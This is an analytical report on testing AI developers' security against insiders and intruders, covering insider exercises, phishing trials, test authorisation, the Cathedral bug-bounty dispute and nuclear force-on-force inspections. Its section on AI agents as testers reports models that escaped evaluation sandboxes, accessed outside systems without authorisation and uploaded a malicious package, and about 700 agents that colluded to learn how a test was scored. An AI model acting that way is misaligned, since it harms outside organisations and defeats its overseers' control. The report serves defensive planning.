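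Such an exercise can test several controls:

- The volunteer can check whether their access matches what the company's records say it should be. The same test works for someone who has just changed jobs or left, since a forgotten account is a common and rather dull way for access to outlive its purpose.
- Under a two-person rule, the volunteer can depart from the procedure in an agreed, harmless way. The control team then sees whether the partner notices, objects and tells anyone.
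- A colleague who is in on the exercise can report an invented concern about the volunteer. The control team measures how long the report takes to reach someone who can suspend the volunteer's access.
- The monitoring team's performance is measurable too. It may raise an alarm quickly but need days to work out which employee caused it.

The IAEA advises planners to assume that someone involved in the response could be an adversary. A developer can test for this simply by checking who receives an alert about a system administrator. If only that administrator receives it, the developer has found a serious weakness without deceiving anybody.

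Testing whether defences can detect slow theft takes longer. The IAEA says evaluators should take into account that repetition makes detection more likely. For example, if an insider removes something in 200 small parts, and each removal has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 87%. But if the monitoring ignores transfers that small, the chance is zero however many times the insider repeats them. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the monitoring adds small events together or judges each one separately.

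Collusion is harder to test because so many combinations of people are possible. The IAEA suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as separated duties, instead of acting out every combination.

A few successful trials are also weak evidence. If partners under a two-person rule report the volunteer in ten out of ten independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%, but by then everyone would probably know about the exercise.

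The IAEA recommends performance tests but gives no results from real insider exercises. A developer that ran such an exercise would have little to compare its results with.

### Two cases at AI companies

The clearest public cases of alleged or proven insider wrongdoing at AI companies involve other secrets than model weights.

US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. The engineer allegedly was not authorised to enter the room and had earlier used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The complaint also alleges that security staff later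 found a similar recorder in the engineer's unattended bag.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026, a Chinese news report relaying the *Wall Street Journal*). In October a judge ordered the engineer held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). On 24 November the judge released the engineer on $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

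In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The stolen files described the chips and systems in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors said Ding copied them over about a year, starting in May 2022, while secretly involved with technology companies in China.

Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as a reason to tighten controls on what employees can access. That could be good advice even if the engineer is acquitted, because somebody put a recorder in the room. But two cases can't show how common insider theft is, because undetected thefts never come to court.

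Each case suggests a test. A developer could leave a harmless, inactive object in a meeting room and measure how long someone takes to find and report it. Anthropic planned in 2024 to sweep its premises for surveillance devices, and such sweeps would be a natural occasion for this test. The Google case supports testing whether monitoring can detect copying that continues for months, which a two-week exercise would probably miss.

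### What trials of simulated phishing found

Phishing is sending messages that trick people into giving away a password or opening something harmful. Many employers send simulated phishing emails to their own staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. This tests only unwitting insiders, but it has produced much better data than other insider tests.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Between January and October 2023, the centre sent more than 19,500 employees simulated phishing emails about once a month, using ten different messages. It randomly assigned each person to one of five groups for the whole trial. In four groups, people who clicked saw training material, which was either general or specific to the email and either static or interactive.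 In the fifth, they saw only an error page.

Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and people who had recently taken the centre's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Over half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Completing more static training was associated with worse results.

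The choice of email mattered far more. Some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%, so a security team could report a large improvement just by sending emails that are easier to spot. Ho and colleagues argue that every assessment of training needs a comparison group that receives none. A developer that wants to claim its staff are getting better at spotting attackers needs one too.

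Other trials disagree about how much training helps. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which covered 14,000 employees over 15 months, voluntary training did not help and may have made people more likely to click. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found some benefit but attributed it to the reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the material. In a randomised trial of about 4,000 employees at an American financial technology company, Rozema and Davis (2025) found that interactive training raised the rate of phishing reports by 37% compared with no training. Reporting is a different outcome from clicking, and arguably a more useful one to measure, because a single prompt report can alert the defenders while other people are still clicking.

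In the San Diego trial, a median of 10% of recipients failed each simulation. If an attacker sent such an email to 50 people, and each had an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click would be

1 − 0.90^50 ≈ 99.5%.

If training lowered each person's chance to 8%, the figure would still be 98.5%, and even at 2% it would be about 64%. An AI developer should not rely on nobody clicking, though its engineers may well be harder to fool than hospital staff. It would learn more by assuming that someone has clicked and testing what an attacker could reach from that person's account.

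### Bribes, threats and other tests to avoid

TIBER-EU forbids testers from bribing, threatening or blackmailing staff. An AI developer should adopt the same rule, partly because these acts may be crimes.

An employee who believes a fake threat against their family suffers fear before anyone can explain that it was an exercise, and the explanation may not repair the damage. A fake bribe can ruin the career of someone whom no real attacker would ever have approached. If the company then dismisses that person, it punishes them for an offence that its own test led them to commit.

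Tempting custodians as a test would also reveal little about how they would respond to a real approach. Someone who turns down $10,000 from a stranger might accept $1 million, or give in when an old friend asks for help with a debt. A refusal today is little evidence of what the same person would do after a divorce or a bad performance review. To estimate how many custodians would yield, a developer would have to tempt many of them in many different ways, and the estimate would still not cover the pressure a state could apply.

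Fake approaches could also damage a defence that works. Staff who know that the company sends fake recruiters might assume that a real recruiter is another test. Some would report the approach anyway, but others might ignore it or play along to see what happens.

A company can test whether employees report an odd approach without testing whether they can be bought. A tester could contact an employee under an invented name, ask a question slightly outside what the employee should discuss, and offer nothing. The company would count reports and not record what the employee would have been willing to do. The ECB says a TIBER-EU test can include ruses by email, by phone and in person, and it tells firms to get a thorough legal analysis of the limits. It asks for the same care before anyone gathers information about employees from public sources or the dark web, collects their passwords, or enters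 the firm under a false identity.

How far these tests should go is a matter of judgement, but I would leave out anything that exploits an employee's debts, health, relationships or immigration status, even though a real attacker would look for these.

### Consent, privacy and trust

The volunteer who plays the dishonest employee can give specific consent after learning what the exercise involves and who will know about it. They should be able to withdraw without giving a reason. Even so, an employee's consent to an employer's request is rarely quite free. The employee may worry about refusing a manager, so it would be better for the request to come from someone with no say over their pay or promotion.

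The volunteer's colleagues cannot agree to a specific test in advance without losing the surprise, but the developer can give them general notice. The IAEA recommends a written policy on acceptable computer use that tells staff what monitoring to expect. A developer could add that it sometimes runs unannounced exercises, and list the methods it will never use. It could ask custodians, whose jobs involve the most intrusive checks, to agree to this list before they take the post, so that anyone who objects can choose another job.

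Employment and privacy law may rule out some checks. The IAEA lists medical records, financial records and social networks as possible sources for judging trustworthiness, but acknowledges that national laws may restrict their use. The SL5 draft also allows monitoring to vary between jurisdictions. A developer with offices in several countries might therefore be unable to apply the same checks to two people with identical access. It could then limit what the less thoroughly checked person can do alone, but it would need legal advice on whether that is fair.

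Personnel records are particularly awkward to use in these tests. The NIST control text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce cites "compelling evidence" that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with co-workers. It also warns that using these records could raise serious privacy concerns, and calls for lawyers and privacy officials to be involved. The control team can avoid using anyone's real file by inventing one for the volunteer, then test whether human resources and security staff would connect the warning signs in it.

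The company also has to decide what happens to people who fail an exercise. The IAEA wants staff to know that deliberate violations bring sanctions, and it wants them to report unusual behaviour without fear of discipline. These aims are compatible if the company treats a mistake in an exercise differently from a deliberate breach. An employee who expects punishment for clicking on a link has a reason to hide it, which leaves the company worse off than if the employee had reported it. Managers usually need only the results for a team or procedure, not the names of individuals.

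Evidence on how staff feel about these tests is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees who had received simulated phishing emails were mostly favourable about them, though they had volunteered to be interviewed. Other research they cite found stress, fatigue from too many warnings, and lower confidence among employees in their own ability to cope. A developer that depends on staff loyalty could weaken it with tests that feel like traps. It would help to explain the exercise promptly afterwards and to fix the faulty procedure before retraining the person who followed it.

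### If nobody tests it, it is an assumption

A serious objection to this restraint is that a hostile state would probably choose the methods the tests leave out. A developer that never tests whether its custodians would resist a bribe is assuming that they would, and its most confident security claims may depend on that assumption.

The objection is correct about vetting. No exercise described here can show that background checks have kept out the right people, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks can keep them out. Tempting staff would not fill this gap, for the reasons given above, but the developer can make its security depend less on whether vetting worked. It can assume that any one custodian has agreed to help an attacker, give a volunteer that custodian's access, and see how far the volunteer gets. If the other defences stop the volunteer, the developer has evidence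 that they protect against a single disloyal custodian, without having to find one.

The same approach can work for senior people. Anthropic recommends that the industry eventually protect weights even against a developer's chief executive, and a chief executive can volunteer too. In the exercise, the chief executive might make an improper request to a custodian, who should refuse it and report it. This puts the custodian in an unpleasant position, so the company should promise beforehand that nobody will suffer for refusing an order that breaks the security rules, and end the exercise as soon as the custodian responds.

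The number of people an attacker could win over at once remains untested. A developer with a two-person rule assumes that an attacker will not win over two custodians who could satisfy the rule together. It should state this assumption in any claim about its security, perhaps as "we assume that no more than one custodian is working for an attacker at any time". Outsiders could then dispute it, and a government that knows how often foreign services recruit people in such jobs might be able to tell the developer whether it is reasonable.

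## Authorising the test and running it safely

A tester inside a building at night looks like a burglar, and the visit is lawful only with permission from someone who has the authority to give it. In 2019, two testers in Iowa went to jail because officials disagreed about who had that authority. An employee can volunteer to play a dishonest colleague but cannot give permission on behalf of a landlord, a software supplier or the police officer who answers an alarm.

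### An arrest in Iowa

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and several buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, two Coalfire employees, De Mercurio and Wynn, set off an alarm in the Dallas County Courthouse and stayed to meet whoever came. They recall in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that six officers checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff arrived and sent them to jail. They faced felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison, and they say the magistrate who dealt with them that morning did not know the state had hired them.

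The Associated Press (2019) reported that the state courts used space in the courthouse, but the county owned and protected it. State officials said they had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not "forced entry into a building". Yet the Associated Press noted that the contract seemed to outline plans to break into that courthouse and two other buildings. The testers say their client had specifically asked for covert entry after hours.

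The courts then paid a law firm to investigate. According to the Associated Press, the firm found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision, but no deception or ill intent by the court administrators or Coalfire. The investigators thought the greatest problem was that neither had considered the effect on the counties. They said the state courts appeared to have authority over security in their own courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but were unsure whether it extended to the rest of the building. The testers had less trouble at the Judicial Branch's own headquarters, where they said a state trooper came across them, checked their authorisation and let them carry on.

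The county dropped the charges after talks with Coalfire, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. The testers sued the county and the sheriff, and on 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, they settled with the county for $600,000. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, their lawyer, Diaz (2026), called the dispute a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. Diaz also complained that the Judicial Branch had distanced itself from the people it hired, and that its legal immunity kept the testers from holding it to account in court. The testers say the settlement confirms that the state had authorised their work, but a settlement does not decide who had authority over the building.

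Iowa also lost some of its ability to test. In October 2019 the state's chief justice banned physical break-ins at courthouses and any entry by testers outside business hours. The same order required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve it personally, with advice from sheriffs and building security. Legal review and a call to the sheriff would probably have prevented the arrest. The ban on break-ins seems harder to justify, since it stops the courts from finding out what a burglar could do at night.

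### Consent from everyone who could object

The AI developer from earlier sections, which has its own office and a leased data centre, could easily repeat Iowa's mistake. It would need several permissions, each covering only part of the test.

| Who consents | What they can usually permit | What they cannot permit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | Attacks on the company's own systems and office | Entry to areas that someone else controls |
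| The data-centre operator | Entry to the halls it runs; tests of its cameras and alarms | Attacks on other tenants' equipment |
| The building's owner | Entry to shared areas, such as a lobby or loading dock | Entry to space that a tenant controls under its lease |
| The guard company | Tests of how its guards respond | Anything the police do after a guard calls them |
| A software supplier | Tests of systems it runs for the developer | Access to its other customers' data |

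Leases and local law will change some of these entries, so the developer needs a lawyer to check them for each site. The developer can also ask the lawyer which organisations could order the testers to leave at each point on their route. If one of them has not consented in writing, the developer doesn't yet have permission for that part of the test.

When a financial firm is tested, the European Central Bank wants it to tell subsidiaries, critical suppliers and other affected companies about the test in confidence, early in the preparation. The bank says that a contract with the tested firm's full consent will remove many legal concerns, which implies that some remain. For example, a company cannot consent to a crime against someone else.

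Testers also discover routes that nobody planned. If they find that a supplier's maintenance system connects to the developer's network, they should stop at the connection, tell the control team and wait for the supplier's permission. That may take days, and a real attacker would not wait, so the test becomes less realistic. The control team could let the testers continue by giving them access on the far side of the connection, as long as everything there belongs to the developer.

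### What the contract has to settle

European rules forbid testers to bribe, threaten or blackmail staff, for reasons given in the previous section. The ECB's list of forbidden acts also includes:

- destroying equipment without authorisation;
- changing information or systems in an uncontrolled way;
- deliberately interrupting one of the firm's critical functions;
- attacking systems outside the agreed scope;
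- disclosing the results without permission.

The ECB applies the same terms to a firm's own staff when they do the testing. A developer would need to add at least one rule about the weights, because none of these bans clearly covers a tester who copies a model without causing harm or telling anyone. The developer could forbid testers to copy or move any real weights, and have them prove their access as the scope document describes.

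The contract should also say what the testers may do, in words that a police officer called out at night could understand. In Iowa, people disagreed about what the contract allowed, so a list of forbidden acts would not have helped much. The contract should give street addresses, dates and hours, and say explicitly whether testers may enter at night or go into locked areas.

The ECB expects contracts to include indemnities (promises by one party to cover certain losses of another) and terms on destroying data and reporting any breach. Testing companies must carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence, but that may not cover a tester's legal defence after a wrongful arrest. After the Iowa case, a careful tester would probably ask the client to confirm the authorisation immediately, at any hour, and to pay for a lawyer if the police do not accept it. A developer should agree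 readily, since it benefits when good testers are willing to take the job.

A developer should not accept a riskier test merely because the testers have a larger insurance policy. Insurance can pay for a damaged server or a day's lost business, but it can't undo a model leak.

### Telling the police

According to Diaz, the plan in Iowa was to keep the test secret from law enforcement so that the results would be valid. That reasoning is sound, because if every patrol officer knows about a test, a guard or receptionist may soon know too. But one state senator said the operation had put both the testers and the officers at risk of harm, and that risk seems to me more important than secrecy wherever guards or police carry guns.

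A developer can tell the police about the test without telling its own defenders. The control team could brief one senior officer from each force that might respond, including any with overlapping jurisdiction, and agree on how the dispatcher will reach that officer during the test. The testers would carry a signed letter that the police could verify without relying on the testers. The briefing has to reach the most senior official. In Iowa, the first officers to arrive accepted the testers' authorisation, and the trouble began with a more senior official who, as far as public accounts show, had not been warned.

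If the police object, the developer should change the plan. It could limit physical entry to hours when a member of the control team is in the building, or use an announced drill. Either change gives weaker evidence about the night shift, but nobody should run a surprise break-in against the wishes of armed officers who might respond to it.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's open invitation

Some companies authorise testing in advance by anyone who follows their published rules. Under a bug bounty programme, outside researchers may look for flaws in a company's systems and claim a reward for reporting them. In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old startup that sells AI security tools, used Anthropic's programme to do something closer to a red-team exercise.

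Cathedral's AI agents found a way into some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through sales, administrative and other software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

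Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the *Washington Post*, Anthropic says that Cathedral did not fully follow the rules, did not accurately disclose everything it did inside the systems and exaggerated what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft report at the newspaper's request, thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

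Under the programme's rules, as Anthropic published them on 7 May 2026, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists. They must not deliberately read communications or other data on Anthropic's systems, and must not keep any. If Cathedral's researchers deliberately opened internal messages, that would seem to break these rules, however few they read. But the public accounts do not establish what they opened or why. Cathedral's defence refers to best practice, which may be looser than Anthropic's rules, so both companies could be telling the truth about how much data Cathedral saw.

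Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", act in good faith and follow the policy. This promise does not bind the suppliers whose software the agents exploited, just as Iowa's state courts could not clearly give permission on the county's behalf. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers, but telling a company about a flaw afterwards is not the same as having its consent to exploit it.

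The two cases went wrong in different ways. The Iowa testers' client had asked for the work, but the contract was ambiguous and the client's authority over the building was uncertain. Cathedral had detailed rules, but apparently no agreed plan and nobody at Anthropic assigned to supervise this test. A control team with a shared record of what the testers did could have settled much of the later argument quickly.

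A bug bounty is a good way to find flaws in software, but it cannot replace a full-spectrum test. Anthropic's rules forbid researchers to deceive its staff and offer no rewards for physical intrusion or the involvement of insiders.

### Guards, blanks and lasers

Nuclear exercises are more obviously dangerous, because they bring together armed guards and people pretending to attack them. The second guard force, which stays on real duty, protects the site from actual attackers, but the people in the exercise also need protection from one another.

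The guards and attackers in the exercise fire blanks, and laser equipment simulates the shots. The NRC supplies the equipment for the exercises it runs. This equipment has extra safety features and is tested and calibrated to a US Department of Energy standard. NRC staff considered letting plants use their own equipment but decided against it, partly because the safety features were not standardised.

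Controllers supervise the exercise but do not fight in it. Beforehand, the plant writes out the planned events and the controllers' part in them, and works out how to simulate anything too dangerous to do for real. Controllers affect the result as well as safety, because if they make serious enough mistakes, NRC inspectors may be unable to tell whether the defence worked.

An AI developer staging a mock assault on a data centre would need most of this, including enough guards for two shifts at once. A smaller test, such as whether guards answer an alarm within 15 minutes, might need only one controller beside the alarm panel and another with the testers. Either controller should be able to stop the drill immediately if a guard reaches for a weapon or someone gets hurt.

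### Halting a covert test

A covert network test has no second guard force, so the same analysts have to catch both the testers and any real intruder, without knowing that some of what they see is a test. This puts a lot of responsibility on the control team.

Under TIBER-EU, the control team can order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it is worried about damage to a system. It must assess the risks before the test, then update the assessment when the scenarios are ready and during the attack. The ECB also tells firms to make sure beforehand that they have backups and can restore the systems in scope. One of the risks it lists is incomplete restoration, where some of the testers' changes remain after the test ends.

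The control team members at the top of the reporting chain also have to stop false alarms from leaving the company, and the team agrees in advance how to do this. Otherwise the company might warn the national computer emergency team or share details with other companies, which could then spend days looking for an attacker who does not exist.

The control team's power to intercept reports is dangerous if used carelessly. Suppose an analyst reports a strange login in the sixth week, and a member of the control team assumes it came from the testers and tells the analyst to wait. If it came from a real thief, the delay gives the thief time to reach the weights. The control team should check every alarm against the testers' log before holding back a report. If the testers can't account for the login within a few minutes, the company should treat it as a real intrusion and pause the test, so that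 analysts have only one intruder to look for.

If a developer is unsure whether an alarm is real, it should let the alarm reach the police. A false alarm would waste time and cause some embarrassment, but if the control team suppresses a real one, someone could steal the model.

### A calendar from notice to joint review

The published European periods for a test add up to more than a year. The European Commission (2025) requires the attack to last at least 12 weeks, with a length in proportion to the size and complexity of the test. The report deadlines come from DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide to the same rules. The table applies these periods to a hypothetical test that begins on 4 January 2027 and uses all the time available for preparation.

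| Dates | What happens | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The authority sends its notice | Start |
| By early April | The firm submits a project plan, contact details and a code name | Within 3 months of the notice |
| By early July | The firm finishes the scope document and hires the testers | Within 6 months of the notice |
| 5 July to 15 August | The intelligence provider researches the firm and proposes scenarios | Roughly 4 to 6 weeks; 6 used here |
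| 16 to 29 August | The testers write their plan, and the control team and authority approve it | 2 weeks, assumed for this example |
| 30 August to 21 November | The testers attack | At least 12 weeks |
| By 19 December | The testers report | Within 4 weeks of the attack's end |
| By 30 January 2028 | The defenders report, and both sides review the attack together in purple teaming | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |

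The whole test takes 56 weeks, including 12 weeks for the attack. The testers can run their scenarios one after another or at the same time. The attack ends only when the control team, the intelligence provider and the test manager all agree to end it.

A nuclear exercise is much shorter. If NRC inspectors began on the same Monday, the planning week described earlier would run from 4 to 8 January. The plant would then have three weeks to prepare while the mock attackers rehearsed, and the exercise week would run from 1 to 5 February. The inspection could therefore be over before the European firm had submitted its first documents. The NRC can move this fast partly because the attackers start from a finished scenario and do not have to find their own way in. It also has permanent procedures for its inspectors, approved attackers and its own equipment, all of which an AI developer would have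 to arrange for its first exercise.

A developer could shorten the European calendar, since the six months for preparation is a maximum. It should still allow enough time to get consent from landlords and suppliers, because getting consent may well be the slowest part. If it also wants an announced drill for its guards, it should hold the drill after the covert attack, because guards who have just rehearsed for intruders are likely to be unusually alert.

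In 56 weeks an AI company may replace its best model more than once, so a scope document that names one model could be out of date before the attack starts. It would be safer to describe the target by its function, for example "wherever the company stores the weights of its most capable model".

### When the testers are AI agents

Cathedral's 12 hours show why a developer might want its red team to include AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents are fast, and the developer could run them far more often than a human team. But in 2026 agents also went beyond the limits of several security tests.

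Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

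OpenAI's case, the July attack on Hugging Face mentioned at the start, involved many more agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

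In all these cases the companies were measuring what their models could do, not testing a client's defences. A testing company would presumably watch its agents more closely on a client's live systems. But a full-spectrum test removes one of the safeguards the companies thought they had. Any contact with a real system is a clear warning when an agent is supposed to stay inside a simulation, but an agent testing a developer's defences is supposed to attack real systems, and only the scope document shows which ones it may attack.

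A written scope is therefore not enough for an agent. The developer should also restrict the network so that the agent can reach only approved systems, and have someone other than the agent's operator check the restriction before the test starts. A human should approve each new system before the agent accesses it. This would slow the agent down, but it would prevent it from moving on to a supplier's software before anyone had asked the supplier for permission.

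The rules for halting a test have to change too. Anthropic found its first three incidents when it reviewed transcripts afterwards, so a rule allowing someone to stop the test would have been no use unless that person was watching. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar put the number of runs in that review at 141,006 and asked whether the company can now affirm that there were no other incidents. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a red team that made 10,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one such incident, and with enough runs an incident would become likely. The true figure for a live test could be much higher or lower, because it depends on how many of Anthropic's runs had any connection to the outside world.

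The weekly reports that European supervisors accept are also too infrequent for agents that can get into a company's systems in half a day. The control team would need a live record of what the agents do, and a way to stop them that does not depend on their following an instruction. The team could cut the agents' network connection and cancel their logins from a system they cannot reach. If there are several agents, the team should stop them all at once, since METR's findings suggest that information held by one may already have reached others.

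Stopping the agents doesn't undo what they have done. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it could have harmed strangers even after the model had stopped. The halt plan therefore needs people who can find and remove whatever the agents leave behind, and who know which outside organisations to warn.

The contract should make the testing company as responsible for its AI agents' actions as for its employees'. A developer also has to be careful about using its own model, because a misaligned agent may then be searching for a way to its own weights. Agents could do much of the early work on the outer systems, but human testers should take the last steps towards the weights.

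## Keeping the test independent and unrehearsed

A lawful and safe test can still provide little evidence of security if the defenders have learned what is coming or the organisation under test has influenced its attackers. American nuclear sites have a long public record of both problems. In April 2026 the NRC decided that, after the current three-year inspection cycle, it would stop running mock attacks on power plants and instead watch the plants run their own.

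### Three protections and where they came from

The NRC has run force-on-force inspections regularly since 1991, at first about once every eight years at each site, according to its *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. In the early programme the NRC chose what the attackers would try to destroy, but the industry supplied the attackers. They were police officers, guards from other plants and guards from the same plant, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), so some guards were defending the plant against their own colleagues.

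Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998 and that 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a long-standing critic of the NRC. Lyman also says the NRC provided the attackers, which conflicts with the inspector general's account. According to Lyman, the industry pressed the NRC to cancel the programme, and it did so that summer. The NRC restored it after the programme's leader and other staff objected and the dispute reached the press. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Lyman says the NRC was on course to agree when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular.

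The NRC suspended the exercises after those attacks and tried out new ones at 14 plants. It found that the mock attackers did not always fight as well as a credible enemy would. In November 2004 it launched a redesigned programme with better-trained attackers and an exercise at every plant at least once every three years. Congress put the three-year interval into law in 2005. The law also requires the NRC to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results", as far as the NRC thinks necessary.

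NRC staff list three protections that serve this purpose:

- The mock adversary force is independent of the plant's guards.
- The government supplies the standardised laser equipment that simulates the shots. Whoever maintains it could affect who wins.
- The NRC writes the scenarios with minimal help from the plant.

None of these applies when the NRC observes an exercise that the plant runs itself.

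### Who manages the attackers

The first protection has caused the most argument. In 2003 NRC staff gave the commissioners five options for creating a better mock adversary force and recommended that the NRC set standards while the industry recruited and trained the team. Guards would join the team for two or three years, then return to their own plants and teach what they had learned. A team of NRC employees would have required about 40 new staff, and the NRC could not have hired and trained them by its October 2004 deadline.

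The staff's paper did not mention that the Department of Energy had offered in writing to provide the attackers, and the commissioners chose the industry team. The inspector general concluded that the Department's offer was a workable plan and that the commissioners should have seen it.

In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, hired the security company Wackenhut to run that team. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. In *POGO's letter to NRC Chairman Diaz criticizing nuclear industry lobbyists' improper influence*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a "blatant conflict of interest" and argued that nobody would trust the results, however closely the NRC watched. An NRC manager also worried that Wackenhut might attack plants guarded by its competitors harder than the ones it guarded itself.

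The institute and Wackenhut promised that the head of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, not to the head of the guard business. They also promised that the team would recruit from every plant, including those that Wackenhut's rivals guarded, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General thought these steps reasonable. Its investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked the scenarios. They also thought the NRC's inspectors could probably detect a compromised exercise. But the promises were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. No one could guarantee that the two halves of Wackenhut never shared information. In March 2006 the manager responsible for keeping them apart took an operations post elsewhere in the company.

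An inspector would probably not notice a team planning a slightly less inventive attack on a site it is friendly with, though they may notice attackers who lose on purpose.

The investigators also found a weakness in how exercise dates were handled. The NRC had given the lobby group six months of the exercise schedule, although the group needed it only to pass it on to Wackenhut. Two NRC contractors had the schedule for three years. The investigators learned that someone on loan to the lobby group from a plant owner may have told the owner about an exercise at one of its plants. Plants received ten weeks' official notice anyway, so an early leak would mostly have given the guards more time to train. A leaked scenario is worse, and *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that auditors from GAO, which investigates for Congress, watched three inspections and saw a lapse that may have revealed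 something about the planned attack to the guards.

Two teams now play the attackers, one managed by the Nuclear Energy Institute and the other by the plant owners Entergy and NextEra. NRC inspectors and advisers from US Special Operations Command oversee both. The teams are independent of the guards they attack but not of the industry, which once objected that a permanent team might become too good. A red team that AI developers shared through a trade body would be more independent than testers each developer picked alone, but the developers would have a similar interest in limiting how skilled it became.

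### What the NRC decided in April 2026

The commissioners decided in a memo dated 2 April 2026 to change the programme in two stages. The current three-year cycle began on 1 January 2026.

| | At the start of 2026 | For the rest of the cycle | After the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises at each plant | The NRC runs one and observes one that the plant runs | The same | The NRC observes one that the plant runs |
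| Scenario for the NRC's exercise | The NRC writes it | The plant may write it around targets, lines of attack and attacker characteristics that the NRC selects; the NRC must approve it | There is no NRC-run exercise |
| Attackers and laser equipment for the NRC's exercise | Industry-managed team; government equipment | The same | The NRC moves away from providing either |
| How the NRC describes the outcome | Effective, ineffective or indeterminate | As weaknesses to learn from and correct | The memo does not say |

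NRC staff must give the commissioners a plan for the second stage by June 2028. The memo also tells them to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's equipment and attackers, and to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. It does not say who will choose the targets once plants run the exercises.

The staff had recommended nearly the reverse. They wanted the second NRC exercise mentioned earlier, and they wanted the NRC to stop observing the plants' own exercises. Lyman says the staff never offered the option that the commissioners chose, and the staff's paper does not include it.

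In its public explanation, the NRC cited 25 years of experience, the savings in inspection effort described earlier, and a recent law and an executive order that call for more efficient regulation. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that plants know their own buildings better than the NRC does, so their help will make scenarios more realistic. He added that the NRC will still pick the target.

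The Nuclear Energy Institute formally asked the NRC in July 2025 to stop running its own exercises, let plants lead them instead, and concentrate on credible threats. Industry representatives also wanted to move away from pass-or-fail results. NRC staff agreed on that point, because pass-or-fail labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over the scenarios. A plant that fears an official failure has a strong reason to argue for an easier attack. Removing the label weakens that motive but also makes it harder for outsiders to learn that a plant lost an exercise.

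The staff acknowledged that if plants write the scenarios, quality might vary and people might doubt the test's independence. These concerns are stronger for the second stage, when the plant will run the whole exercise.

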